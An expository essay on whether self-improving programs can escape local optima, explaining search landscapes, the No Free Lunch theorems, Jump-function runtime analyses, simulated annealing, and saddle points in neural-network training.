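# Can a self-improving system escape local optima, and how complex must it be to do so?

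## What a local optimum is and what the question asks

Optimisation is the search for the best member of a set of candidates, such as the shortest delivery route, the fastest enzyme, or the program that passes the most tests. These sets are usually far too large to check every candidate, so many methods search locally. They start from one candidate, make a small change, keep it if the result scores better, and repeat. Such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that none of the search's small changes improves, even when much better candidates exist elsewhere.

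A system that improves itself faces the same difficulty. A program that rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that raise its test score is running a local search over versions of itself. It may run out of changes that help, even though a far better program exists that it cannot reach. Researchers in the theory of artificial intelligence have not settled whether such a system can get past that point or how complex it must be to do so. Evolutionary biology and statistical physics have older versions of both questions.

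### Landscapes and moves

The objective is the score that a search is meant to raise. (In neural-network training, the score is usually a loss, which training lowers instead.) The move set is the collection of changes the search can make in one step. Together they define a landscape in which each candidate is a place, its score is its height, and two places are neighbours if a single move leads from one to the other. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced this picture in 1932 to describe evolution, with reproductive success as the height.

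A search can get stuck even when the candidates are only two bits long. Suppose 00 scores 1, 01 and 10 score 0, and 11 scores 2. A climber that flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 00 forever, because both possible moves lower its score to 0. The worse candidates between 00 and 11 form a valley. Its width is the number of moves from one side to the other (here two), and its depth is the drop in score (here one point).

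If the climber can flip both bits at once, it can go from 00 to 11 in one step, so 00 is no longer a local optimum, although no score has changed. Whether a candidate is a local optimum therefore depends on which moves are allowed. The computer scientist Terry Jones made this the central point of a general model of search. In *One Operator, One Landscape*, he argued that each operator, meaning each rule for making new candidates from old ones, has its own landscape. An algorithm that both mutates single candidates and recombines pairs of them therefore searches more than one landscape, and a local optimum on one may not be a local optimum on another.

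Allowing larger moves gives a search more neighbours to check. A string of 100 bits has 100 neighbours if the search flips one bit, 4,950 if it flips exactly two, and about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> if it may flip any number. In that last case every candidate neighbours every other, so local optima cannot exist, but checking all the neighbours means checking the whole set. Escape is always possible in this trivial sense, so the question is how much computation it takes and whether a method that uses less than exhaustive search can achieve it.

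Adding a third bit also lets the climber get from 00 to 11, without any larger move. The climber still flips one bit at a time, and the eight strings have these scores: 000 scores 1, 001 scores 1.2, 011 scores 1.5, 111 scores 1.8, 110 scores 2, and the remaining three score 0. When the third bit is 0, the scores are the same as in the two-bit problem, including the valley. But from 000 the climber can now flip the third bit (1.2), then the second (1.5), then the first (1.8), and then flip the third bit back (2). It takes four moves to change two bits, but every move raises the score.

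An extra dimension adds places where an exit might be, but whether there is one depends on the scores. If 001 scored 0.9 instead of 1.2, the climber would still be stuck at 000. If the third bit had no effect on the score, 000 and 001 would form a plateau, a group of connected candidates at equal height. The climber could step back and forth between them by neutral moves, which leave the objective the same, but would never find a way up because the valley would border both.

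When candidates vary continuously, as the weights of a neural network do, a search can also stall at a saddle point. The surface with height *x*² − *y*² has one at the origin, where the slope is zero but the surface rises along *x* and falls along *y*. A small step along *x* would be an improvement, so the origin is not a local optimum, but a method that uses only the slope has no direction to follow there.

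### The improver and what it improves

In the examples so far, only the string changes. The rule that flips bits and compares scores stays the same. That rule is the improver, the part of a system that proposes and selects changes. It relies on an evaluator, the part that measures the objective. Most software that people describe as self-improving also has a fixed improver that changes some other part of the system.

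Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used this difference to distinguish three levels in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better, as computer viruses do to avoid detection. Self-improvement tunes a program to its task, as a genetic algorithm does when it finds better parameter settings, but leaves the underlying method mostly unchanged, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement also requires each version to be better than the last at producing the next one, so that the system can replace its whole approach more than once. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as recursive self-improvement, but buying more memory would not. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the recursive level.

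A program that rewrites its own code can still get stuck at a local optimum. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, which someone then applies to its own code. To use invented figures, the first pass might gain 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, and after a few more the program would settle at a version it can no longer speed up.

More recent definitions are less strict. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sorts systems by how long a change lasts and what it affects: local improvement revises behaviour within one episode and then vanishes, persistent adaptation carries over into later use, and recursive development changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or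 admit later updates. Both definitions would include a system whose improver changes but gets no better, whereas Yampolskiy would exclude it because he expects recursive gains to grow with time. Much of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement already exists comes from writers using different tests. Yampolskiy's stricter test is the relevant one for escape, because an improver that merely changes may still have no move that leads out of a local optimum.

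*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) connects this to the move set. It treats a coding agent as a language model with frozen parameters plus the surrounding code (prompts, tools, tests), which the agent can edit. Improvement levels off if the set of programs the agent can reach is fixed, but may continue if that set grows. For example, an agent that keeps failing on an unreliable test might write a small script to isolate the fault. The script gives it a new move without any change to the model. The paper adds that reaching more programs is not enough, because the tests must grow too. That seems right, since a search can't make use of a better program if its evaluator doesn't rate that program as better.

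### Where the question was posed

Yampolskiy also stated the problem of local optima for self-improving systems directly, though only in passing. He observed that if the landscape of possible designs contains local maxima, it may be impossible to guarantee that a system never becomes less intelligent, even for a moment, while it improves itself. For example, the two-bit climber at 00 cannot cross the valley by single flips without breaking this guarantee.

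However, the guarantee applies to the versions a system adopts, not those it tries out. A system that can build a very different successor, test it separately and switch only if it performs better may cross a valley without ever adopting a worse version. To do this, it needs to make a change large enough to reach the far side, and it needs an evaluator that is reliable there.

According to Yampolskiy, nobody knows how intelligent a system must be to begin recursive self-improvement. He guesses roughly human level, but allows that less might be enough or that even the human level might fall short, since human programmers carry their own source code in their DNA and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He says the minimum size of the starting program, or "seed", is also unknown. If it is very small, blindly trying programs one by one might find it. The idea of a threshold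 is older, and Yampolskiy quotes John von Neumann on a critical size below which automata can build only simpler automata. He also collects arguments that no system can improve itself recursively at all.

"How complex must it be?" is thus several questions under one name. Minimal complexity can mean any of the following:

- Search equipment: the moves, memory and acceptance rules that a search needs. For the two-bit trap, a two-bit flip is enough.
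- Dimensions: the number of independent ways in which a candidate can vary. In the example above a third bit opened a rising path for a climber with no new equipment.
- Program length: the size of the shortest program that can begin the process, which is what Yampolskiy asks about the seed.
- Competence: how good the system must already be at devising and judging changes, which is what he asks about minimum intelligence.

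A program that lists all possible programs up to some length, and looks for a proof that one of them is an improvement, can be short and needs no insight into design. Yampolskiy notes that this kind of search is sure to find a superior solution if one exists, but that it would take too much computation to run in practice. The minimum program length may therefore be low even when the running time is impractically long, and a low minimum implies nothing about competence.

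In the competence sense there may be no fixed level to look for. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, modelled a research system, human staff included, whose AI tools help to build the next generation of AI. Whether small gains in capability grow or die away over successive rounds depends on one ratio:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* measures how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that effect which survives review, testing and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains amplify when the ratio *χa*/*σ* is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. A laboratory could raise the ratio above 1 by integrating AI-written work more efficiently, even if its models became no more capable, and the ratio could also fall back below 1. In one version of the model, capability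 *x* runs from 0 to a limit at 1, and *σ* equals 2/(1 − *x*). If *χa* stays at 3, the ratio starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when *x* reaches one third, and keeps falling as *x* rises.

Burtsev offers these scenarios as conditional demonstrations, not forecasts. The model also has no valleys, because capability is a single quantity and progress along it only slows. It addresses when improvements compound, not whether a system stuck at a local optimum can leave it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the dynamics of recursive self-improvement poorly understood and allows that the process may fizzle out early, not least because good enough evaluation may not keep pace.

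### No search method is best on every landscape

A longer move opened one trap and an extra dimension opened another, so one might hope for a method that does well against all of them. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there is none. Averaged over all possible objectives on a finite set of candidates, any two search algorithms perform equally well:

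$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

In this formula, *f* is an objective, *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the algorithms, and *d* is the sequence of scores an algorithm has obtained after testing *m* different candidates. The theorem covers black-box methods, which learn about the objective only by testing candidates. The theorem holds because, if every assignment of scores is equally likely, the scores already obtained carry no information about the rest, so no choice of which candidate to test next is better than any other.

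You can check the two-bit problem by hand. There are twelve ways to assign the scores 2, 1, 0 and 0 to the four strings. In four of them the 1 and the 2 are at opposite corners, which creates the trap described above. In the other eight, a rising path leads to the 2 from every other string. Random search without repeats takes 2.5 tests on average to find the 2. A simple hill climber starts at a random string, tests the neighbours of its best string in random order, and moves whenever the score rises. Once it has tested all those neighbours, it tests any remaining strings. It averages 2.375 tests on the eight arrangements without a trap and 2.75 on the four with one, so its average over all twelve is exactly 2.5, the same as random search.

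The climber does have an advantage on the eight landscapes, and the theorem allows it. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint restate a sharper form of the theorem, that all algorithms tie on a set of objectives if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that whenever the set contains one objective, it also contains every reshuffling of that objective's scores. The twelve landscapes form such a set, but the eight do not. Igel and Toussaint prove that capping the number of local optima anywhere below the largest number possible breaks the closure. With one-bit moves on strings of *n* bits, that largest number is 2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, half of all candidates, and few people would expect a practical problem to have that many.

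They also calculate that closed sets make up a vanishing share of all possible sets of objectives, but this is a weaker result. McDermott (2019) points out in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that practical problems are not drawn at random from all possible sets, so the count has little bearing on them. The argument from a cap on local optima does not assume that they are drawn this way.

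If the theorem doesn't hold for some class of problems, one method can beat another on that class, but we still don't know which method is better. Wolpert and Macready insist that a problem's structure justifies the choice of an algorithm only if someone knows that structure and builds it into the algorithm. McDermott, however, argues that the general-purpose methods in common use may already suit the problems people care about, even where nobody has explained why.

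Yampolskiy cites the theorem as a reason why a universal search through possible minds would be infeasible, since such a search has no information to narrow the options. This argument applies to a self-improving system that knows nothing about which rewrites tend to help. An experienced programmer knows something about which ones do, and the theorem doesn't limit how far a search can get by using that knowledge.

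## The Jump function, a test problem with a gap of known width

The Jump function is an artificial problem with a valley of known width, so it is possible to calculate how long a search will take to cross it. Nobody can do this for most practical problems, because nobody knows how wide their valleys are. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener analysed the function in 2002, and it has become the usual test of how evolutionary algorithms handle local optima. These algorithms improve solutions by random variation and selection.

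### The function and the cost of escape

A candidate is a string *x* of *n* bits, and |*x*| is the number of ones in it. With a gap of *k*, the score is

$$\text{Jump}_k(x) = \begin{cases} k + |x| & \text{if } |x| \le n-k \text{ or } |x| = n \\ n - |x| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *n* = 100 and *k* = 4, a string of all zeros scores 4, and each 1 adds a point, up to 100 points for a string with 96 ones. Strings with 97, 98 and 99 ones score only 3, 2 and 1, and the string of all ones, the global optimum, scores 104. All 3.9 million strings with 96 ones are local optima, and each is exactly four bit flips from the global optimum.

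The simplest algorithm that theorists study on this problem, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps a single string. At each step it copies the string, flips every bit of the copy independently with probability *p* (usually 1/*n*), and replaces the original unless the copy scores worse. The climb to 96 ones takes fewer than 2,000 steps on average. From there, only one outcome is an improvement: the copy must flip all four zeros and leave all 96 ones alone. The expected waiting time is one divided by the probability of that event:

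$$\frac{1}{p^k (1-p)^{n-k}}$$

At *p* = 1/*n* the first factor is *n*<sup>*k*</sup> and the second is between 1 and *e* (about 2.72), so the escape time is of order *n*<sup>*k*</sup>. In the example, escape takes about 262 million steps, and with a gap of 5 it would take about 26 billion. The algorithm also accepts copies with equal scores, so it drifts among the strings with 96 ones. These neutral moves don't help, because all of those strings are equally far from the optimum.

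Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017) showed in *Fast Genetic Algorithms* that the usual flip rate is a poor choice here. The waiting time is shortest at *p* = *k*/*n*, which gives 19.7 million steps in the example. The higher rate slows the climb by making single flips rarer, but the climb still takes fewer than 10,000 steps. A wrong guess at the gap gives the wrong rate, and missing the best rate by a fixed percentage multiplies the waiting time by a factor that grows exponentially with *k*. At a gap of 4 the penalty is still modest, with waiting times of 43 million steps at 2/*n* and 73 million at 8/*n*.

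### Finding the right flip rate without knowing the gap

The gap is rarely known in advance, so Doerr and colleagues proposed drawing a new flip rate at every step. The rate is *α*/*n*, where *α* is a whole number from 1 to *n*/2, drawn with probability proportional to *α*<sup>−*β*</sup> for some constant *β* above 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, so large values are uncommon but not negligible. With *β* = 1.5 and 100 bits, 43 per cent of steps use the usual rate of 1/*n*, which keeps the climb fast, and about 5 per cent use 4/*n*. Averaging the escape probability over all the rates gives about 66 million steps for a gap of 4. That is a quarter of the number needed at the usual rate and a little over three times the number needed at the best rate.

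Doerr and colleagues proved that, for *β* below 3 and every gap *k* up to *n*/2, the heavy-tailed version's expected time is at most a constant times *k*<sup>*β*−0.5</sup> times that of the best fixed rate for that gap. They also proved that no way of randomising the rate can keep the expected time within a constant multiple of √*k* times the best time at every gap. In their experiments with a gap of 8, on strings of 20 to 150 bits, the heavy-tailed version was at least 2,000 times faster than the version with the usual rate.

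Rajabi and Witt (2020), in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*, use the search's own failures to set the rate, a method they call stagnation detection. The rate is *r*/*n*, with *r* = 1 at the start, and a counter records how many steps have passed without an improvement. When the counter exceeds

$$2\left(\frac{en}{r}\right)^r \ln(nR)$$

When the count of failed attempts reaches a threshold, *r* rises by one and the counter restarts. Any improvement sets *r* back to 1. The threshold is high enough that if a better string exists *r* flips away, the chance of missing it is at most 1/(*nR*)<sup>2</sup>, where *R* is the number of different scores the objective can take. Reaching the threshold without an improvement is therefore good evidence that the search should look further away.

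In the example, *R* is 101. The search moves on from *r* = 1 after about 5,000 steps, from *r* = 2 after another 341,000 and from *r* = 3 after another 13.7 million. It often escapes during that third phase, because a rate of 3/*n* is nearly as good as 4/*n*. On average it takes about 21 million steps in total, hardly more than a search set for the gap from the beginning. Rajabi and Witt proved that for gaps up to order *n*/ln *n* the expected time is at most a constant times (*en*/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For gaps small compared with √*n*, this matches the expected time of the best fixed rate up to a constant factor, so stagnation detection avoids the extra factor that heavy tails add.

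This search adjusts itself in only one small way, by changing *r* in response to its own results. The rule for changing *r* stays fixed, and every success resets *r* to 1, so nothing from crossing one valley helps the search cross the next. By Yampolskiy's definitions this is parameter tuning, well short of recursive self-improvement.

Rajabi and Witt also constructed a function on which stagnation detection fails. Each string has two parts, of which the first improves by single flips and the second by pairs of flips in small blocks. If the first part gets nine tenths of the way before the second is complete, the scoring leads the search to a local optimum, and escaping it requires flipping about a tenth of all the bits at once. In the simplest version of the function, a search with a fixed rate of 1/*n* almost always ends at that local optimum, while one with a fixed rate of 2/*n* almost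 always finds the global optimum in order *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. Stagnation detection stays at 1/*n* because single flips keep bringing improvements until the search reaches the local optimum. Its counter can raise the rate only after failures accumulate, and by then the escape takes exponential time.

### Combining two solutions

A search that keeps several strings can also combine them. Dang, Friedrich and colleagues (2016), in *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity*, analysed a genetic algorithm that does this by crossover. It picks two parent strings at random from its population and builds a child by taking each bit from one parent or the other with equal chance. It then mutates the child, adds it to the population and discards the string with the lowest score.

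Suppose both parents have 96 ones and their zeros lie in eight different places. The parents disagree at those eight positions and share a one everywhere else. The child is all ones if it inherits the one at all eight positions, which has a probability of 1 in 256. Mutation must also leave the child unchanged, which happens a little over a third of the time, so it takes about 700 attempts on average. The expected number of attempts grows as 4<sup>*k*</sup> instead of *n*<sup>*k*</sup>, so it hardly depends on the length of the string.

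Two such parents are hard to get because populations tend to fill up with copies of one string, and crossing two identical strings produces the same string. Dang and colleagues proved that some diversity arises without special measures, because once mutation has produced a second local optimum, crossover followed by mutation can quickly produce more. Even slight diversity helps. If two parents differ in the position of only one zero, a quarter of their children have three zeros instead of four, and mutation then needs to flip only three bits. This is why the bound Dang and colleagues obtained for the usual flip rate and a population of about *n* is of order *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> log *n* for fixed *k*.

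A rule that keeps the strings different speeds up the search much more. When strings tie for last place, the algorithm can discard the one whose removal leaves the others as different as possible. With this rule, a population of two is enough, and the expected time is of order *n* log *n* + *nk* log *k* + 4<sup>*k*</sup>. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) later obtained the 4<sup>*k*</sup> term from diversity that evolves without such a rule, in a variant where several offspring of the same crossover compete.

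### Accepting worse solutions

None of the algorithms so far ever replaces its best string with a worse one. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts worse solutions. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) explains the name by analogy with a solid that settles into its lowest-energy arrangement if it cools slowly. The search tries a random neighbour of its current candidate and moves there if the score is no worse. If the score is lower by Δ, it still moves with probability *e*<sup>−Δ/*T*</sup>. The temperature *T* starts high, so the search accepts worse candidates more often at first, and then falls according to a cooling schedule. If the temperature is constant, the procedure is the Metropolis algorithm.

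If the temperature falls too fast, the search can freeze at a local optimum. Bruce Hajek found the exact limit in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). From each candidate, consider the path to a global optimum that falls least below its starting score, and let *d*\* be the largest such fall over all candidates. Provided that the temperature tends to zero, the probability of being at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if

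$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} e^{-d^*/T(t)} = \infty$$

For the schedule *T*(*t*) = *c*/ln(1 + *t*), this condition holds exactly when *c* is at least *d*\*.

In the two-bit trap, for example, the search must accept a drop of one point to get from 00 to 11, so *d*\* is 1. With *c* = 1, the probability of accepting that drop at step *t* is 1/(1 + *t*). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the search is certain to leave 00 eventually. With *c* = ½, the probability is 1/(1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>. These probabilities add up to only about 0.64, so the search may stay at 00 forever.

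Hajek's guarantee can take too long to be useful. On Jump with 100 bits and a gap of 4, a search that flips one bit at a time must fall from a score of 100 to 1 to cross the gap, so *d*\* is 99. Cooling to a temperature of 1 on the fastest schedule the theorem allows would take *e*<sup>99</sup> steps, or about 10<sup>43</sup>, although there are only about 10<sup>30</sup> strings to check. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis make the more general criticism that this kind of analysis cannot even establish that annealing is better than exhaustive search.

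They describe mixed practical results for annealing. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, annealing with faster cooling beat repeated local search but consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan algorithm, which decides as it runs how many links of the tour to change at once.

### Width and depth

Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, compared search methods that accept worse solutions with methods that refuse them, using valleys whose width and depth can be set separately. Each valley lies along a winding path of strings, with a single bit flip between neighbours. Along the path, the score falls steadily from a first peak to the bottom of the valley and then rises to a higher peak. Strings off the path score so badly that the search stays on it.

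The (1+1) algorithm must jump from the first peak in one step to a point on the far slope that is at least as high. If that point is *ℓ*\* bit flips away, the expected time is of order *n*<sup>*ℓ*\*</sup>, however deep the valley is. The Metropolis algorithm crosses the valley one bit flip at a time. It accepts each downward step only with some probability, and the probability of accepting several in a row shrinks roughly exponentially with the total drop divided by the temperature.

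The following figures are for strings of 10,000 bits and a temperature of 1. In the first valley, the score drops one point per step for four steps and then rises one point per step for five.

| Valley | Expected tests, refusing worse solutions | Expected tests, Metropolis |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps down, five up | order of 10<sup>32</sup> | 2.7 million |
| Same width, twice as deep | order of 10<sup>32</sup> | 80 million |
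| Same depth, twice as wide | order of 10<sup>64</sup> | 6.9 million |

Width still has some effect on the Metropolis search, and Oliveto and colleagues' result requires each step to be steep enough, relative to the temperature, for the search to favour moving uphill. They proved the same dependence on depth for an algorithm that imitates a natural population in which harmful mutations occasionally spread.

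Jump has the opposite shape, with a valley only four flips wide but 99 points deep. Once a search enters the valley, 97 of the 100 bits are ones, so far more flips lead back than forward. *Does Comma Selection Help to Cope with Local Optima?* shows that on Jump, an evolutionary algorithm that discards all its parents in every generation is, apart from lower-order terms, no faster than its counterpart that keeps the best. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021), by contrast, studies a problem with many small valleys, where a broad class of algorithms that keep one solution and never accept a worse one needs at least order *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. Metropolis is significantly faster there. Whether accepting worse solutions helps therefore depends on the shape of the valleys, and a search that has just reached a local optimum has little information about that.

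### Results from 2026

*Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) sharpens the bounds for an algorithm that makes the jump in two stages. The algorithm first makes *λ* copies with a high flip rate and keeps the best one. It then crosses that copy with the original *λ* times, taking only a small share of bits from the copy, which undoes most of the harmful flips. When the flip rate and the share are both √(*k*/*n*), each copy in the first stage has a chance of about (*k*/*n*)<sup>*k*/2</sup> of flipping all the right bits. The second stage has a similar chance of keeping them, up to a factor that depends on *k*.

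Because the two stages happen one after the other, their test counts add instead of multiplying. If *λ* is about (*n*/*k*)<sup>*k*/2</sup>, the escape takes that many tests times a factor exponential in *k*. The 2026 analysis narrows the number of rounds to about *e*<sup>*k*</sup>. For 100 bits and a gap of 4, a rough calculation gives on the order of 100,000 tests, but choosing these settings requires knowing the gap.

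*Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) automates both the design and analysis of such algorithms. Language models propose a search algorithm for a class of problems and write a proof that bounds its expected runtime, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts or rejects the proof. The process starts from random search and never runs the algorithms against each other. On the problem class CycleUncover, it produced an algorithm with an expected runtime of order *n*<sup>2</sup>, whereas the (1+1) algorithm needs exponential time.

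Twelve of 15 runs with leading models ended with a verified bound. In nine of them, the bound was polynomial without relying on offline computation, which this kind of analysis does not count. Every runtime in this field has the same limitation, since it measures how many candidates a search tests but not the work of choosing them.

### What the symmetry leaves out

Jump's score depends only on the number of ones, so all its local optima are alike. Each has exactly one exit. Doerr and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason for the function's popularity, but practical landscapes are unlikely to have it.

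There may be several ways to cross a valley. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) studies a version of Jump in which the strings closest to the optimum score well again. If the local optima are six flips from the optimum and every string within two flips of it scores well, flipping any four of the six zeros is enough to escape. There are 15 ways to choose those four, so the escape is about 15 times faster than across an ordinary gap of four. On such problems, a mixture of stagnation detection and heavy-tailed mutation can beat either method alone.

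Jump also makes crossover look better than it generally is. Every zero in a local optimum is a mistake, whatever the other bits are, so taking ones from two parents always brings the child nearer to the optimum. Two good computer programs, however, may solve the same task in incompatible ways, and a mixture of them may not run.

Heavy-tailed mutation depends less on the symmetry. Doerr and colleagues also applied it to networks with two groups of nodes, where every node in one group is linked to every node in the other. The task is to choose the fewest nodes that touch every link. The smaller group is the best answer, but a search can settle on the larger one. If the smaller group has *m* nodes and the network has *n*, escaping takes at least order *n*<sup>*m*−1</sup> steps at the usual flip rate. With heavy-tailed mutation, it takes about 2<sup>*m*</sup> times a small power of *n*, as long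 as *m* is at most a third of *n*.

The symmetry also lets a search find the optimum quickly if it records its failures. Starting from a string with 96 ones, the search tests flipping each bit separately. Flipping a one lowers the score from 100 to 99, and flipping a zero lowers it to 3. After 100 tests, the four worst results mark the four zeros, and flipping all four together reaches the optimum on test 101. The (1+1) algorithm makes many of the same tests but discards the results. The shortcut needs only a short list and one rule, but whoever wrote the rule had to know that the flips that lower the score most on their own reach the optimum when combined.

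Escaping this trap therefore requires only one stored string, a comparison of scores and a mutation that can flip any number of bits. An algorithm with only these parts needs on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> tests. A failure counter reduces that to about (*en*/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup>, and a second string, with a rule that keeps it different from the first, reduces the number of tests for the leap to about 4<sup>*k*</sup>. Extra dimensions make the trap harder to escape. Doubling the string to 200 bits while keeping the gap at 4 raises the plain algorithm's escape time about sixteenfold, to 4.3 billion steps, because the new bits add more ways to miss and no path around the valley.

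## Gradient descent in large neural networks

Extra dimensions make Jump harder, but researchers have argued that neural networks have few bad traps because their landscapes have so many dimensions. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and its loss measures its errors on the training data. Each weight is a dimension of the landscape, and large networks have billions of them. Training lowers the loss, so the local optima here are local minima.

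A search over bit strings has to test its neighbours one by one. Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the loss in every dimension at once and takes a step downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, ∇*L* is the gradient (the list of slopes), and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The method stops at any critical point, where the slope is zero in every direction. A critical point may be a local minimum, a local maximum or a saddle point.

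### Curvature and the share of minima

The slope is zero at every critical point, so telling them apart requires the curvature. The Hessian of a network with *N* weights is an *N* × *N* table of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each weight changes. Its eigenvalues *λ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *λ*<sub>*N*</sub> are the curvatures along *N* perpendicular directions. Near a critical point *w*\*, moving a distance *v*<sub>*i*</sub> along each direction changes the loss to approximately

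$$L(w^*) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i v_i^2$$

The loss rises along directions with positive eigenvalues and falls along those with negative ones. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if the signs are mixed, it is a saddle point. The earlier example of a saddle point, *x*² − *y*², has eigenvalues 2 and −2 at the origin. An eigenvalue of zero doesn't determine whether the point is a minimum, since *x*³ and *x*⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at the origin, but only *x*⁴ has a minimum there.

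The simplest argument that local minima are rare assumes that each curvature is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* are positive is then 2<sup>−*N*</sup>, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten weights and 10<sup>−301</sup> for a thousand.

The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, however. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, studied symmetric matrices with normally distributed random entries. The probability formula for their eigenvalues contains a factor |*λ*<sub>*i*</sub> − *λ*<sub>*j*</sub>| for every pair, so eigenvalues that lie close together are unlikely, much as electric charges on a line push each other apart. Normally about half of them are below zero. Forcing them all above zero squeezes every pair, and the number of pairs grows as *N*², so the chance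 that all are positive falls as

$$P_N \approx e^{-\frac{\ln 3}{4}N^2} \approx e^{-0.2747N^2}$$

The difference already appears in small matrices. For *N* = 2 the exact probability is 0.146, not 0.25, and for *N* = 3 it is 0.025, not 0.125.

A random matrix is still a poor model of the Hessian at a critical point. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) studies Gaussian random fields, which are random surfaces whose heights are normally distributed and vary smoothly. At the critical points of such a surface, all the Hessian's eigenvalues can shift upwards together without getting closer to each other, which makes minima far less rare than in the random matrix model. Its formulas imply that minima make up roughly *e*<sup>−*N*</sup> of all critical points.

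| Model of the curvatures | Chance that all ten are positive |
|---|---|
| Independent signs | 1 in 1,000 |
| Random matrix, leading term of the formula | 1 in 850 billion |
| Random matrix, curve fitted to simulations | 1 in 70 trillion |
| Gaussian random field, leading term | 1 in 22,000 |

Minima can be numerous even if they are a small share of critical points. If the number of critical points grows as 5<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of dimensions, a ten-dimensional surface would have 9.8 million critical points and about 440 minima, and both numbers would keep growing exponentially with *N*. High dimension therefore does not remove local minima from a random surface, and the argument for neural networks depends on how high those minima lie.

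Bray and Dean found that a critical point's height largely determines its share of downward directions. At the surface's average height, a typical critical point has as many downward directions as upward ones. Halfway between the average height and a lower critical level, about 20 per cent of a typical point's directions lead down. Below the critical level, typical critical points are minima. Exceptions become exponentially unlikely as *N* grows. A search that stops high on such a surface has therefore almost certainly reached a saddle point, where some directions still lead down.

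Azaïs and Delmas (2025) later narrowed this result in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*. They distinguished three regimes by how fast the volume of the region grows with the number of dimensions, and critical points form layers by height and number of downward directions in only one of them. In some high-dimensional landscapes, such as those of some spin glasses and random constraint problems, a search stays stuck far above the best solution.

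### The test on small networks

In 2014 nobody knew whether the losses of neural networks resembled these random surfaces. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues checked this in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) by finding critical points in the losses of small networks and measuring the curvature of the loss at each one. They trained the networks to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They shrank all the images to 10 × 10 pixels to keep the calculations exact.

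To find critical points of every kind, they used Newton's method, which divides the slope along each direction by the curvature. Dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so the method climbs where it should descend and converges on saddle points, which makes it useful for finding them but bad for training a network. For the digits, they started half of the 200 searches near weights that training had passed through and the other half at random weights.

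In both datasets, critical points with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions, and most lay close to a single rising curve, as the theory predicted. The distribution of eigenvalues moved towards negative values as the loss rose. Its shape differed from the semicircle of the random-field theory, and it had a large peak at zero, so the loss was nearly flat in many directions.

The test supports only the broad outline of the theory, because the networks were tiny and the sample of critical points was not random. Searches that start near a training path find critical points near that path and may miss others elsewhere. Bray and Dean had raised the same concern about numerical studies of glasses, where the way the system is prepared may bias which critical points researchers find.

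### Why saddle points slow a search

If a downward direction exists, gradient descent will usually find it, but may take a long time. Near a critical point, each step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from the point along a direction of curvature *λ* by 1 − *ηλ*. On the surface *x*² − *y*² with a learning rate of ¼, *x* halves at each step and *y* grows by half. If *y* starts at one millionth, it takes 35 steps to reach 1. On the surface *x*² − 0.001*y*², *y* grows by only 0.05 per cent per step, and the same escape takes about 27,600 steps.

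A network that is slowly escaping a saddle point can look stuck at a local minimum. Dauphin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, until its error stalled at 1.0. They then switched to a method that divides the slope in each direction by the absolute value of the curvature there, which enlarges steps in flat directions but keeps them pointing downhill. The error fell to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69, which suggests that the network had stalled near a saddle point. The full matrix of curvatures, the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so they approximated it using 500 directions at a time.

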